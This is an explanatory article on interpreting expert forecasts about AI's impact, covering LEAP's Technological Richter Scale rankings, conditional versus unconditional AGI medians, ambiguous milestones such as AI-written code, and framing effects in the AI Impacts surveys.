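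The question's introduction referred to AI's "net impact on human society". Some people may have taken "net" to mean the good minus the harm. They might give a modest level to a technology that did enormous amounts of both, while someone thinking only about the size of the change would give it a 9 or 10.

LEAP's list also left out the internet, which Silver uses as an example of an 8. Anyone who expected AI to be "as big as the internet" had to choose between an 8, alongside electricity, and a 7, alongside social media.

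Nobody will score the answers, because LEAP's organisers consider the question "inherently subjective". Instead, they offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written explanations. That's a reasonable way to find out what people think and why, but it gave respondents no financial reason to get the level right, unlike LEAP's questions with accuracy prizes.

### The answers in 2025 and 2026

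The panel first answered in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the mean level each group expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

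The expert and superforecaster figures cover the 264 people in those two groups who answered both times, so turnover among respondents can't explain the change. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small rise can mean a large increase in impact. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 multiplies impact by about 1.6, and a rise of 0.39 by about 2.5.

Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. Within nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level, so about a quarter changed their estimate of AI's impact by more than a factor of ten. This suggests that many panel members had no settled view, and that the experts' rise of 0.20 is an imprecise measure of how much the year's news had impressed them.

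The superforecasters' change is easier to see. In 2025, the largest share of them (38%) thought level 7 was the likeliest. In 2026, the largest share (43%) thought it was level 8. Among experts who answered in both years, the share who thought level 8 was the likeliest rose from 38% to 53%.

Experts who answered in 2026 gave, on average, a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for everything lower. Superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts' combined probability for levels 9 and 10 was 35%, only slightly above the 32% in 2025, so much of the rise in their mean probably came from shifting probability from the lowest levels to level 8.

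Murphy and colleagues summarise the 2025 result by saying that the median expert predicts a "technology of the century". This is loose, because each expert gave six probabilities rather than a single prediction. The organisers averaged those probabilities so that they would still add up to 100%. It is more accurate to say that level 8 got the highest average probability, but the other levels together got more than half.

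### Impact so far, impact by 2040 and eventual impact

LEAP is easier to compare with The Curve if we imagine each LEAP expert placing one pin at the level they thought most likely. In 2026, 53% of the experts who had answered both surveys would have pinned an 8, so at most 47% could have pinned a 9 or 10. No attendee at The Curve pinned an 8, so the gap doesn't come only from LEAP asking for probabilities.

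Some of the difference between the two results probably comes from the deadline. LEAP asked about 2040, while the board at The Curve had no date. Respondents there could have ranked AI by what it has done so far, what it will have done by some year they had in mind, or what it will eventually do.

Mowshowitz gave different answers to these questions in a single 2024 post. He said AI had not yet had as much impact as Silver's 7s. But he thought an 8.0 was already "baked in" even if models stopped getting much better, because costs would keep falling and people would learn to use what they had. He expected about an 8.5 with the improvements he felt very confident about, and at least a 10 if AI advanced substantially further. A pollster who asked him to rank AI could have recorded any of these answers, depending on how he understood the question.

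LEAP's panel members also disagreed about AI's level in 2025, which accounts for some of their disagreement about 2040. Most of those with high forecasts thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6, and many thought it had reached 7. Some argued for 8, citing its effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Those with low forecasts often put current AI at 5 or 6.

Silver's examples leave it unclear which kind of impact to count. He puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, even though their effect on most people's daily lives is hard to see. By that standard, AI could rank high for something it might do but hasn't done.

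AI's eventual impact can be far larger than its impact by 2040. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay in Second Thoughts, the newsletter of The Curve's organisers, argues that there is a strong case for AI reaching a 10 within 50 years. Its writer also thinks that predictions of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic. Someone with both views could sensibly pin a 10 at The Curve and give level 10 a low probability on LEAP's question.

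Many LEAP experts may hold a similar view. In the 2026 survey, they forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens by 2100. Their median forecast was 2050, ten years after the deadline in the ranking question.

One panel member argued that big technologies have historically taken a long time to change society. By this member's account, computers took about 25 years, and the internet took 15 years to produce the web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. By the end of 2040, ChatGPT will have been out for 18 years, so if AI followed the internet's timetable, much of its impact would still be to come. Other panel members replied that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

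### How often an 8 turns out to be a 9

The 2026 probabilities show how exceptional experts think AI is, even compared with other major inventions. They gave 70% to level 8 or above, and half of that was for 9 or 10:

(24 + 11) / (35 + 24 + 11) = 35 / 70 = 50%

If AI turns out to matter at least as much as electricity, the experts as a group think it has an even chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture.

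Silver's rarity rule gives a much lower number. For every 100 inventions at level 8, it implies ten at level 9 and one at level 10, so 11 of the 111 inventions, or about 10%, are at level 9 or above. For level 10 alone, the rule gives about 1%, compared with the experts' 16% (11 out of 70).

The experts could still be right, because the rule describes an invention picked at random from those that reached level 8, and they know a lot about AI that sets it apart. Under the rule, the odds of a 9 or 10 rather than an 8 are 11 to 100, while the experts' odds are even. To move from the first to the second, they would need evidence about nine times as likely to appear if AI is heading for 9 or above as if it is heading for 8.

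Panel members with high forecasts thought they had evidence like that. They argued that earlier inventions extended human muscle, memory or reach, whereas AI would add to human intelligence and eventually surpass it. They also expected AI to help improve AI, so its progress would build on itself. A ninefold adjustment isn't absurd if you accept those arguments, but staying closer to 10% makes more sense if you think people could have made a similar case for computers in 1960.

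The 2040 deadline makes the experts' 50% more striking. The rarity rule applies to how inventions rank in hindsight, often centuries later. Eighteen years after Gutenberg began printing books, few Europeans owned a printed book, and people polled at the time would have had little reason to rank the press beside agriculture. An expert who gives AI a 9 by 2040 expects it to rank with such inventions, and to do so unusually fast.

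The 50% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether individual experts were unsure or disagreed with one another.

### Why the expected impact is above 9

The experts' likeliest level was 8 and their mean level was 8.06, but averaging impacts instead of levels gives a higher figure. If an 8 counts as one unit, a 9 as 10 and a 10 as 100, the experts' expected impact is:

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

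The 30% on lower levels adds at most 0.03 units, because even a 7 is worth only 0.1. The total is about 13.8 units, or a level of 9.1.

Level 10 accounts for 80% of that total despite having only 11% of the probability, while level 8, the most likely outcome, accounts for less than 3%. Superforecasters' expected impact is just over 9.0 for the same reason.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), a paper on whether AI fits the pattern of earlier technological revolutions, argues for a similar view. It describes AI as "predictable in its median effects yet carrying singularity-class tail risks". In LEAP's forecast, the middle outcome is something like electricity, but most of the expected impact comes from a much less likely outcome.

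Which number to use depends on the purpose. A school planning its curriculum for 2040 might reasonably prepare for an 8. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for extreme outcomes would make a serious mistake if it planned only for the most likely one. Both could cite the same poll, so a report that "experts rank AI with electricity" is accurate but omits the less likely outcomes that the government needs to consider.

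The 9.1 also depends heavily on the factor of ten. The next table shows the results for other factors, with all the probability below level 8 counted as level 7.

| Impact of each level compared with the last | Level matching the expected impact | Share of expected impact from level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.5 | 31% |
| 3 times | 8.7 | 46% |
| 10 times | 9.1 | 80% |
| 32 times | 9.4 | 93% |

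In every row, the expected impact is above the most likely level. But with a factor of two, level 10 contributes about as much to the expected impact as level 9, and with a factor of ten or more, level 10 accounts for most of it.

### Nobody has measured either factor of ten

Seismologists can check both of Richter's factors using instruments and earthquake records. Each extra magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, or roughly 32 times as much energy, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step.

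Technologies have no equivalent of ground movement. Mowshowitz tried using money instead when he compared microwave ovens with blockchain. He cited an estimate from the AI model Claude that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, compared with a total market value for cryptocurrency of about $2 trillion. But the first figure is a benefit built up over decades, and the second is a price on a particular day, which he considered unreliable. Money hardly works at all as a measure at level 9. Without agriculture, for example, there would be no modern economy, so it's hard to say what share of the economy to credit to it.

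Progress is easier to measure when it concerns a single metric. Grace (2020), an update on a search for abrupt jumps in 37 technological trends, reports ten events that each clearly added more progress on some metric than another century of the earlier trend would have. Another five each added between ten and a hundred years' worth. This is good evidence that sudden leaps happen, but a leap on one metric may change society a great deal or hardly at all.

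The rarity rule is also hard to test by counting inventions, because there is no agreed list of every 8 and every 9. Our World in Data notes that several thousand years passed between the inventions of agriculture, writing and the wheel, while many major inventions followed one another rapidly after 1800. Silver's three examples of an 8 all spread within roughly the past 150 years, though his label implies about one per century. This faster pace doesn't disprove the rule, because 8s and 9s could both have become more common while staying in a ratio of ten to one.

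The count also depends on what people treat as a single invention. LEAP's examples put the Industrial Revolution at 9, but it was a period that included steam engines, factories, mechanical looms and much else, most of which would rank lower on their own. Similarly, someone who takes AI to mean chatbots will give it a lower rank than someone who includes robots, drug discovery and every machine that future AI systems help design.

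The order is the most reliable information in a ranking poll. Someone who predicts a 9 expects more impact than someone who predicts an 8, but we can't be confident that they expect ten times more.

### Whether AI could stop at 9

Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine how AI could reach level 9 without reaching 10 soon afterwards. He thinks AI advanced enough to matter as much as agriculture would probably either be smarter than people already or be able to help build something that was. Creating something smarter than people would make AI a 10.

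If he's right, it may be strange for experts to give a 9 a higher probability (24%) than a 10 (11%). But LEAP asked only about the end of 2040, when AI could be at 9 and still on its way to 10.

A rough calculation shows how long AI would have to stay at 9. Suppose AI is equally likely to reach 9 at any time in the 15 years before the deadline, and always moves up to 10 after the same delay. The delay must then be about ten years (15 × 24/35) for the probabilities at the deadline to be in the ratio 24 to 11. If AI could reach 9 only during the last five years, the delay would be about three and a half years. The experts' answers therefore fit a stay of several years much better than one of a few months, unless the experts expect AI to reach 9 just before the deadline.

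The argument also moves quickly from AI's capabilities to its impact on society, and the scale measures only impact. A laboratory might build AI smarter than any person while hospitals, courts and factories were still adjusting to the previous model. AI would then have the capabilities people associate with a 10 well before its impact reached that level.

The other weak point is the assumption that AI will be good enough at research to produce its own successors. None of Silver's other 9s, such as the wheel, could do this. If AI can, earlier inventions are a poor guide to whether it will stop at 9, but it might stay there much longer if it can speed up only some parts of research.

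### The case for ranking AI with electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for comparing AI with earlier inventions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay is mainly about how quickly AI will change society and who will stay in control, though it's natural to place their view at level 8, with electricity and the internet.

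They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed, and they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. They also see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. This view conflicts directly with Silver's version of level 10, in which AI takes over, but it is compatible with a 9, especially on LEAP's list, which gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of that level.

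Narayanan and Kapoor also call their forecast the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it, so someone could accept it and still give level 10 an 11% chance. They don't claim that progress will stop once their scenario arrives. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The essay therefore supports an answer of about 8 for the next few decades, but doesn't rank AI's eventual importance.

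By November 2026, the two had put more emphasis on how large AI's effects could be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

They explain their position with a two-axis chart, which plots how seriously someone takes AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. They place themselves high on both. A ranking poll combines the two into one number, so a person who gives AI an 8 for 2040 may doubt that the technology will ever do much more, or may think it could do almost anything but will face many obstacles first.

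Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from ten years to seven, and smarter AI wouldn't shorten it further unless the trials changed too. The researchers want to know whether testing could also be made faster, and they don't treat this limit as a reason to dismiss AI.

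LEAP members with low forecasts made the same point about the whole economy. As AI speeds up some kinds of work, whatever it can't speed up matters more. One member compared this to shipping, where a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now if global trade grew dramatically.

Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence on whether AI can produce its own successors. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. That counts against a very quick move from 9 to 10, but only for the agents tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

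Second Thoughts accepts that regulations, politics and other bottlenecks will slow AI down, but only "for a while". It illustrates how AI might get around them with a hypothetical project that lands 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres, where there are no permits to obtain or jobs to lose. The robots build more robots, doubling their number every year to reach about 10 million after ten years. They then double every six months and reach about 10 trillion a decade later.

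The arithmetic is right, but the scenario assumes that robots can already run an entire industrial economy without human help, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. It also begins in 2055, so even if it convinced every member of the LEAP panel, they would have no reason to change their answers about 2040. Likewise, slow hospitals and long clinical trials are good reasons to expect less from AI by 2040, but they are weak evidence of where it will rank a century from now.

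## Read the date given for a milestone

A year is useful only if everyone knows which event it dates, even though it looks more exact than a level on the Technological Richter Scale. People at The Curve could have given very different years for AI-written code because they had different code in mind, and other milestones are just as open to interpretation.

### AI writes most code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast had probably been wrong even if it was about Anthropic alone.

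The answer depended on what counted as code. The table shows Redwood Research's estimates beside two later figures, one from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and one from Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool. Cherny said he hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

| What is counted | Share written by AI | Date |
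|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into shared code, a minority of Anthropic teams | About 90% | October 2025 |
| Lines merged into shared code, all of Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
| One Anthropic engineer's own code | 100% | January 2026 |
| Anthropic's own figure for its code | More than 80% | May 2026 |

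An Anthropic employee said at The Curve in October 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research considers that false, though it would have been about right for some teams. If "most" means more than half, AI was already writing most of the code on some teams by then, while the company as a whole was only just reaching that milestone.

The date for the whole world would also be different. The news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade Amodei's forecast. Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence for either number, but the two counts can be far apart because a lot of code never reaches a finished product.

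People also disagree about what it means for AI to "write" something. Amodei expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do. When Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would soon write most of the code for some of Meta's projects, he excluded autocomplete. One start-up founder told The Information that AI might be writing "or initially drafting" 90% of the code behind the visible parts of websites, which would include code a person then rewrote.

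A large share of AI-written code can also overstate how much AI speeds up engineers. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and AI starts adding 900 lines of scripts that run once. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer still writes as much as before. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader replied that the gain should be at least fourfold if the 90% covered only code good enough to merge. A poll-taker who wants to know how much AI speeds up programming should ask about that directly.

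### AI does remote work

jessicata, a writer who collects and grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, lists several from 2025 about office work. Emad Mostaque expected that by 2026 AI would probably be able to do any job done "on the other side of a screen" better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Ege Erdil gave only about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. Part of the gap may come from the event, because Mostaque was describing what AI could do, while Erdil was extrapolating from revenue, which depends on customers paying for it.

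In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked only about what AI could do. They told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, even if the lab would choose not to. A milestone can therefore count as reached before anyone has built the system. For AI that outperforms people at every task, they asked when machines could do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers", and added "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even with that instruction, respondents' answers differed by decades depending on whether they were asked about tasks or whole occupations.

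The cost limit matters too, and LEAP's organisers have used more than one. In their question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, they counted a capability only if the cost of computing was no more than a professional's salary for the same time. In their question about artificial general intelligence, they allowed five times the cost of human labour. If an AI system costs exactly five times as much as the person it could replace, and its cost halves every year, it meets the looser limit today and the stricter one in about 2.3 years.

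AI may be able to do a task long before it is widely used for it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median economist expected AI to assist with 24.2% of American work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. On this forecast, AI wouldn't assist with most work hours until some time between 2030 and 2050, and it would presumably be later still before AI did most of the work alone.

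### AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery

In 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" by late 2026 or early 2027. As a commenter on jessicata's list pointed out, Anthropic was describing AI that could work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, whereas Nobel-worthy discoveries take years. So the date isn't a forecast of when AI will make such discoveries. AI might match a laureate on every two-week task and still be bad at choosing which tasks to spend a decade on.

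Other forecasters dated the discoveries themselves. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considered a harder milestone. He thought AI was probably three to five years from being able to come up with relativity using the information Einstein had.

A forecast of the prize itself has to allow for the time before the committee awards it. Peter Higgs published his prediction of a new particle in 1964 and received the Nobel Prize in 2013. The science prizes also go to people, so the question has to make clear how much of the work AI must do. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone who thinks it is enough for scientists to use AI as a tool could say this prize already met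 the milestone, but someone who requires AI to choose the problem could not.

LEAP's organisers faced the same difficulty when they asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Their wording covered AI that would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. Those two events could be years apart, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as substantial.

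A poll question can leave much less room for interpretation. The evaluation group METR tests AI on software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. In 2026, LEAP's organisers asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Because the test, the success rate and the length of task were fixed, those gaps are more likely to reflect different views of AI than different readings of the question. The drawback is that you can't tell from a date for software tasks when AI will be able to do an accountant's job.

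### How likely the event is by that year

Even when the event is clear, people attach very different probabilities to the year they name. jessicata's list groups predictions by year. The 2028 group includes Shane Legg, who gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within three years, and Andrew Critch, who gave 75% by the end of 2028. The 2035 group includes Erdil's 30% for remote work, so his median forecast, the year by which he would give a 50% chance, must be later. Reading the headings as medians would make him look more confident than he was.

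Casual forecasts often give no probability. To grade Amodei's "three to six months", Redwood Research had to guess that his median was about four and a half months and that he gave the event roughly a 65% chance of happening within six months. Amodei also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, which people often repeat as something he expected to happen.

The year published for a group may be the median of everyone's 50% years or the most common answer. If nine people answer 2028, 2028, 2028, 2031, 2034, 2037, 2040, 2050 and 2060, the most common answer is 2028 but the median is 2034. Two-thirds of the group think the event will probably happen after 2028.

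The year may also be a **conditional median**, the median year assuming the event happens at all. An **unconditional median** allows for the possibility that the event never happens, so it is always at least as late as the conditional one. Headlines often present conditional medians as unconditional.

### LEAP's date for artificial general intelligence

In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard was people's performance in 2025, and running the system could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent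 human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year on the same assumption was 2047.

To get the overall probability for any year, multiply the conditional probability by 80%:

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
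|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If it rises in a straight line between them, the year is:

2050 + 15 × (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 2057.5

The unconditional median is therefore around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the published year. The gap grows with the experts' doubt that the event will happen. If they had given a 95% chance of it happening before 2100, the unconditional median would be about 2052. If they had given less than 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100.

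This calculation is only approximate. The straight line is a minor problem, because anyone who gave exactly these answers must have a 50% year between 2050 and 2065, whatever the shape of the curve. A more serious problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate lists of answers, and the expert in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other.

An invented panel of three shows how much this can matter:

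| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' unconditional forecasts is 50%. The accurate method is to calculate each expert's unconditional forecast first and then take the median, which requires the individual answers.

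The published post also has a second description of AGI. Its main text gives the definition above, but a footnote describes the date as the first year when a commercial system beats the best human at nearly all non-physical work. That is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote is easier to satisfy in other ways because it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation or the panel's agreement. A commercial system that beat the best human at nearly all non-physical work, but cost a hundred times as much as a person, would count under the footnote but not under the main definition.

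The heading above the results adds to the confusion by giving a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", without the condition that it happens before 2100. A reader who saw only the heading and the footnote would get both the event and its probability wrong.

The condition attached to a date also matters when comparing polls. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is only three years before LEAP's 2050, but the event was much harder because it included physical tasks. Respondents also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, not that the event would happen. The similar dates therefore don't show that the two groups had similar expectations.

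### Turning many forecasts into one

LEAP's organisers usually take the median of each number separately. Murphy and colleagues explain that by "the median expert gives a 25% chance" of some result, they mean the median of all the experts' 25th-percentile forecasts. The medians taken together may not match any one expert's answers.

Grace and colleagues combined whole curves instead. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, with a long tail to allow for late arrivals. Then they averaged everyone's probabilities for each year:

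average probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened by year t, and n is the number of people. The published year is when this average reaches 50%.

The two methods can give different years from the same answers. Suppose three people forecast a milestone as follows:

| By year | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
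|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 2% | 24% |
| 2035 | 70% | 50% | 3% | 41% |
| 2040 | 80% | 65% | 5% | 50% |
| 2090 | 98% | 95% | 50% | 81% |

Their 50% years are 2030, 2035 and 2090, so the median is 2035, but the average curve doesn't reach 50% until 2040. If Carla moved her 50% year from 2090 to 2050, the median would still be 2035, but the average curve would probably reach 50% earlier because her probability for each year would rise.

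Both years are valid. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the average curve takes account of how strongly the others disagree. But a difference between a year calculated by one method and a year calculated by the other doesn't by itself show a change of opinion.

Averaging also makes the early part of the curve hard to interpret. In the AI Impacts forecast, the average chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2027 was 10%. That could mean that every respondent gave 10%, or that a tenth were certain and the rest gave no chance. The actual answers were between these extremes, and individual curves varied widely.

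A fitted gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can represent someone's belief that the event may never happen only as a very long delay. The confidence band that Grace and colleagues drew around their average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but they explain that this was because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

### How much is doubt and how much is disagreement

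LEAP's organisers fit a curve to each person's forecast and pool the curves to describe the full spread of opinion. They can then split the total variance into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Karger and colleagues did the same for their economic forecasts.

| Forecast | Personal doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, all questions that asked for a range | 49% | 51% |
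| LEAP experts, AI-assisted work hours in 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| LEAP experts, share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Economists, US economic growth in 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Economists, share of adults in the labour force in 2050 | 60% | 40% |

The economists' questions probably produced less disagreement because they were mostly about familiar statistics. Everyone can start from the long record of economic growth in the United States. There is hardly any record of drugs discovered by AI, so experts have to decide for themselves what to compare them with.

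When most of the variance comes from each expert's own doubt, replacing some of the experts would change the forecast relatively little, and anyone using it should plan for a wide range of outcomes. When most of it comes from disagreement between experts, the forecast depends heavily on who answered, and their explanations are worth reading because some experts may know something the others don't.

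A published range may cover either part or both. For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, and LEAP's organisers gave three ranges around it:

- The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement.
- The median lower quartile was 9% and the median upper quartile was 28%, which indicates a typical expert's doubt.
- The middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, which includes both.

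If LEAP's organisers followed their usual practice with the AGI question, the years 2039 and 2065 are like the second of these ranges. They are a rough measure of how unsure a typical expert was about the date, but not of how far apart the experts were. The experts' median years could all have been close to 2050 or spread across the century.

The pooled range isn't necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that pooling reliable individual forecasts in this way can produce an unreliable one. They use the pooled range to describe the range of opinion rather than to predict what will happen.

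Karger and colleagues also examined what the economists disagreed about. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy both overall and in the rapid scenario. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for only 0.3% of the total variance in forecasts of 2030 growth, while disagreement about what growth would be at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%.

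A rough calculation shows why the first number is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. This threefold difference hardly affected the economists' forecasts because most of them expected even very capable AI to have a modest effect on growth by 2030.

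The result therefore doesn't show that economists agree about when AI will reach a given level. It also depends on the economists having imagined the same thing when they read each scenario. The rapid scenario combined research, coding, creative writing and robotics. The economists' written explanations suggest that those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, but acknowledge that some of what they counted as disagreement about the economy may have been disagreement about what the AI could do.

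## Measure how far the wording moved the answer

A poll that used only one wording doesn't show how people would have answered another. To find out, organisers must give different wordings to similar groups of people and compare the answers. Researchers use the term **framing effect** for a difference caused by a question's wording or format. In polls about AI, changes of wording have moved predicted dates by decades and one very small probability by a factor of 750,000.

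### Every task or every occupation

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. One random group of 1,714 researchers gave dates for **high-level machine intelligence**, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another random group of 774 gave dates for the **full automation of labour**, the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

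Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concerned feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups started with very different views, and a gap of more than 60 years in all three surveys is hard to explain by chance.

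The direction of the gap is strange. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. But the two groups can't both be right unless "every task" and "every occupation" mean different things.

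Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's lead author, thinks people can reasonably dispute that the two milestones are equivalent. A job involves combining tasks, switching between them and noticing which one needs doing, and some respondents may not have counted those as tasks. If so, some of the gap reflects a real difference between the milestones. It would still be surprising if machines took another 69 years to combine skills they already had.

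Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several other possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Others may have given the date they expected employers to replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

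The earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

The jobs people named are weak evidence against the explanation based on physical work. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). If people had been thinking mainly about the difficulty of building robots, we would expect more of them to have named plumbers and electricians.

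The two sets of questions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It does show that the differences together moved the date by decades. To find out how much the word "occupation" contributed, the organisers would have to change only that word.

A third method gave a date close to the earlier one. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 from the question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations. This somewhat supports the earlier date, though the calculation assumes steady progress and covers one area of AI at a time.

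The wording also affected the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. The first result alone would suggest that researchers hadn't changed their minds, and the second that they had become much more cautious. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively, so the claim that researchers came to expect these milestones sooner that year doesn't depend on the wording.

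### Naming a year or naming a probability

A second experiment in the same survey changed only the answer format. Half of the respondents wrote how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the **fixed-probabilities** format). The other half wrote how likely the milestone was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the **fixed-years** format). Each person kept the same format throughout.

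Answers in both formats are points on the same curve. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" in the first format and "50%" beside 20 years in the second.

For machines that can do every task, the combined forecast reached 50% 17 years after the 2023 survey (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years after it (about 2057) in the fixed-years format. The published year of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight. If all the respondents had used the fixed-years format, the published year would have been about ten years later, even with the same views about AI.

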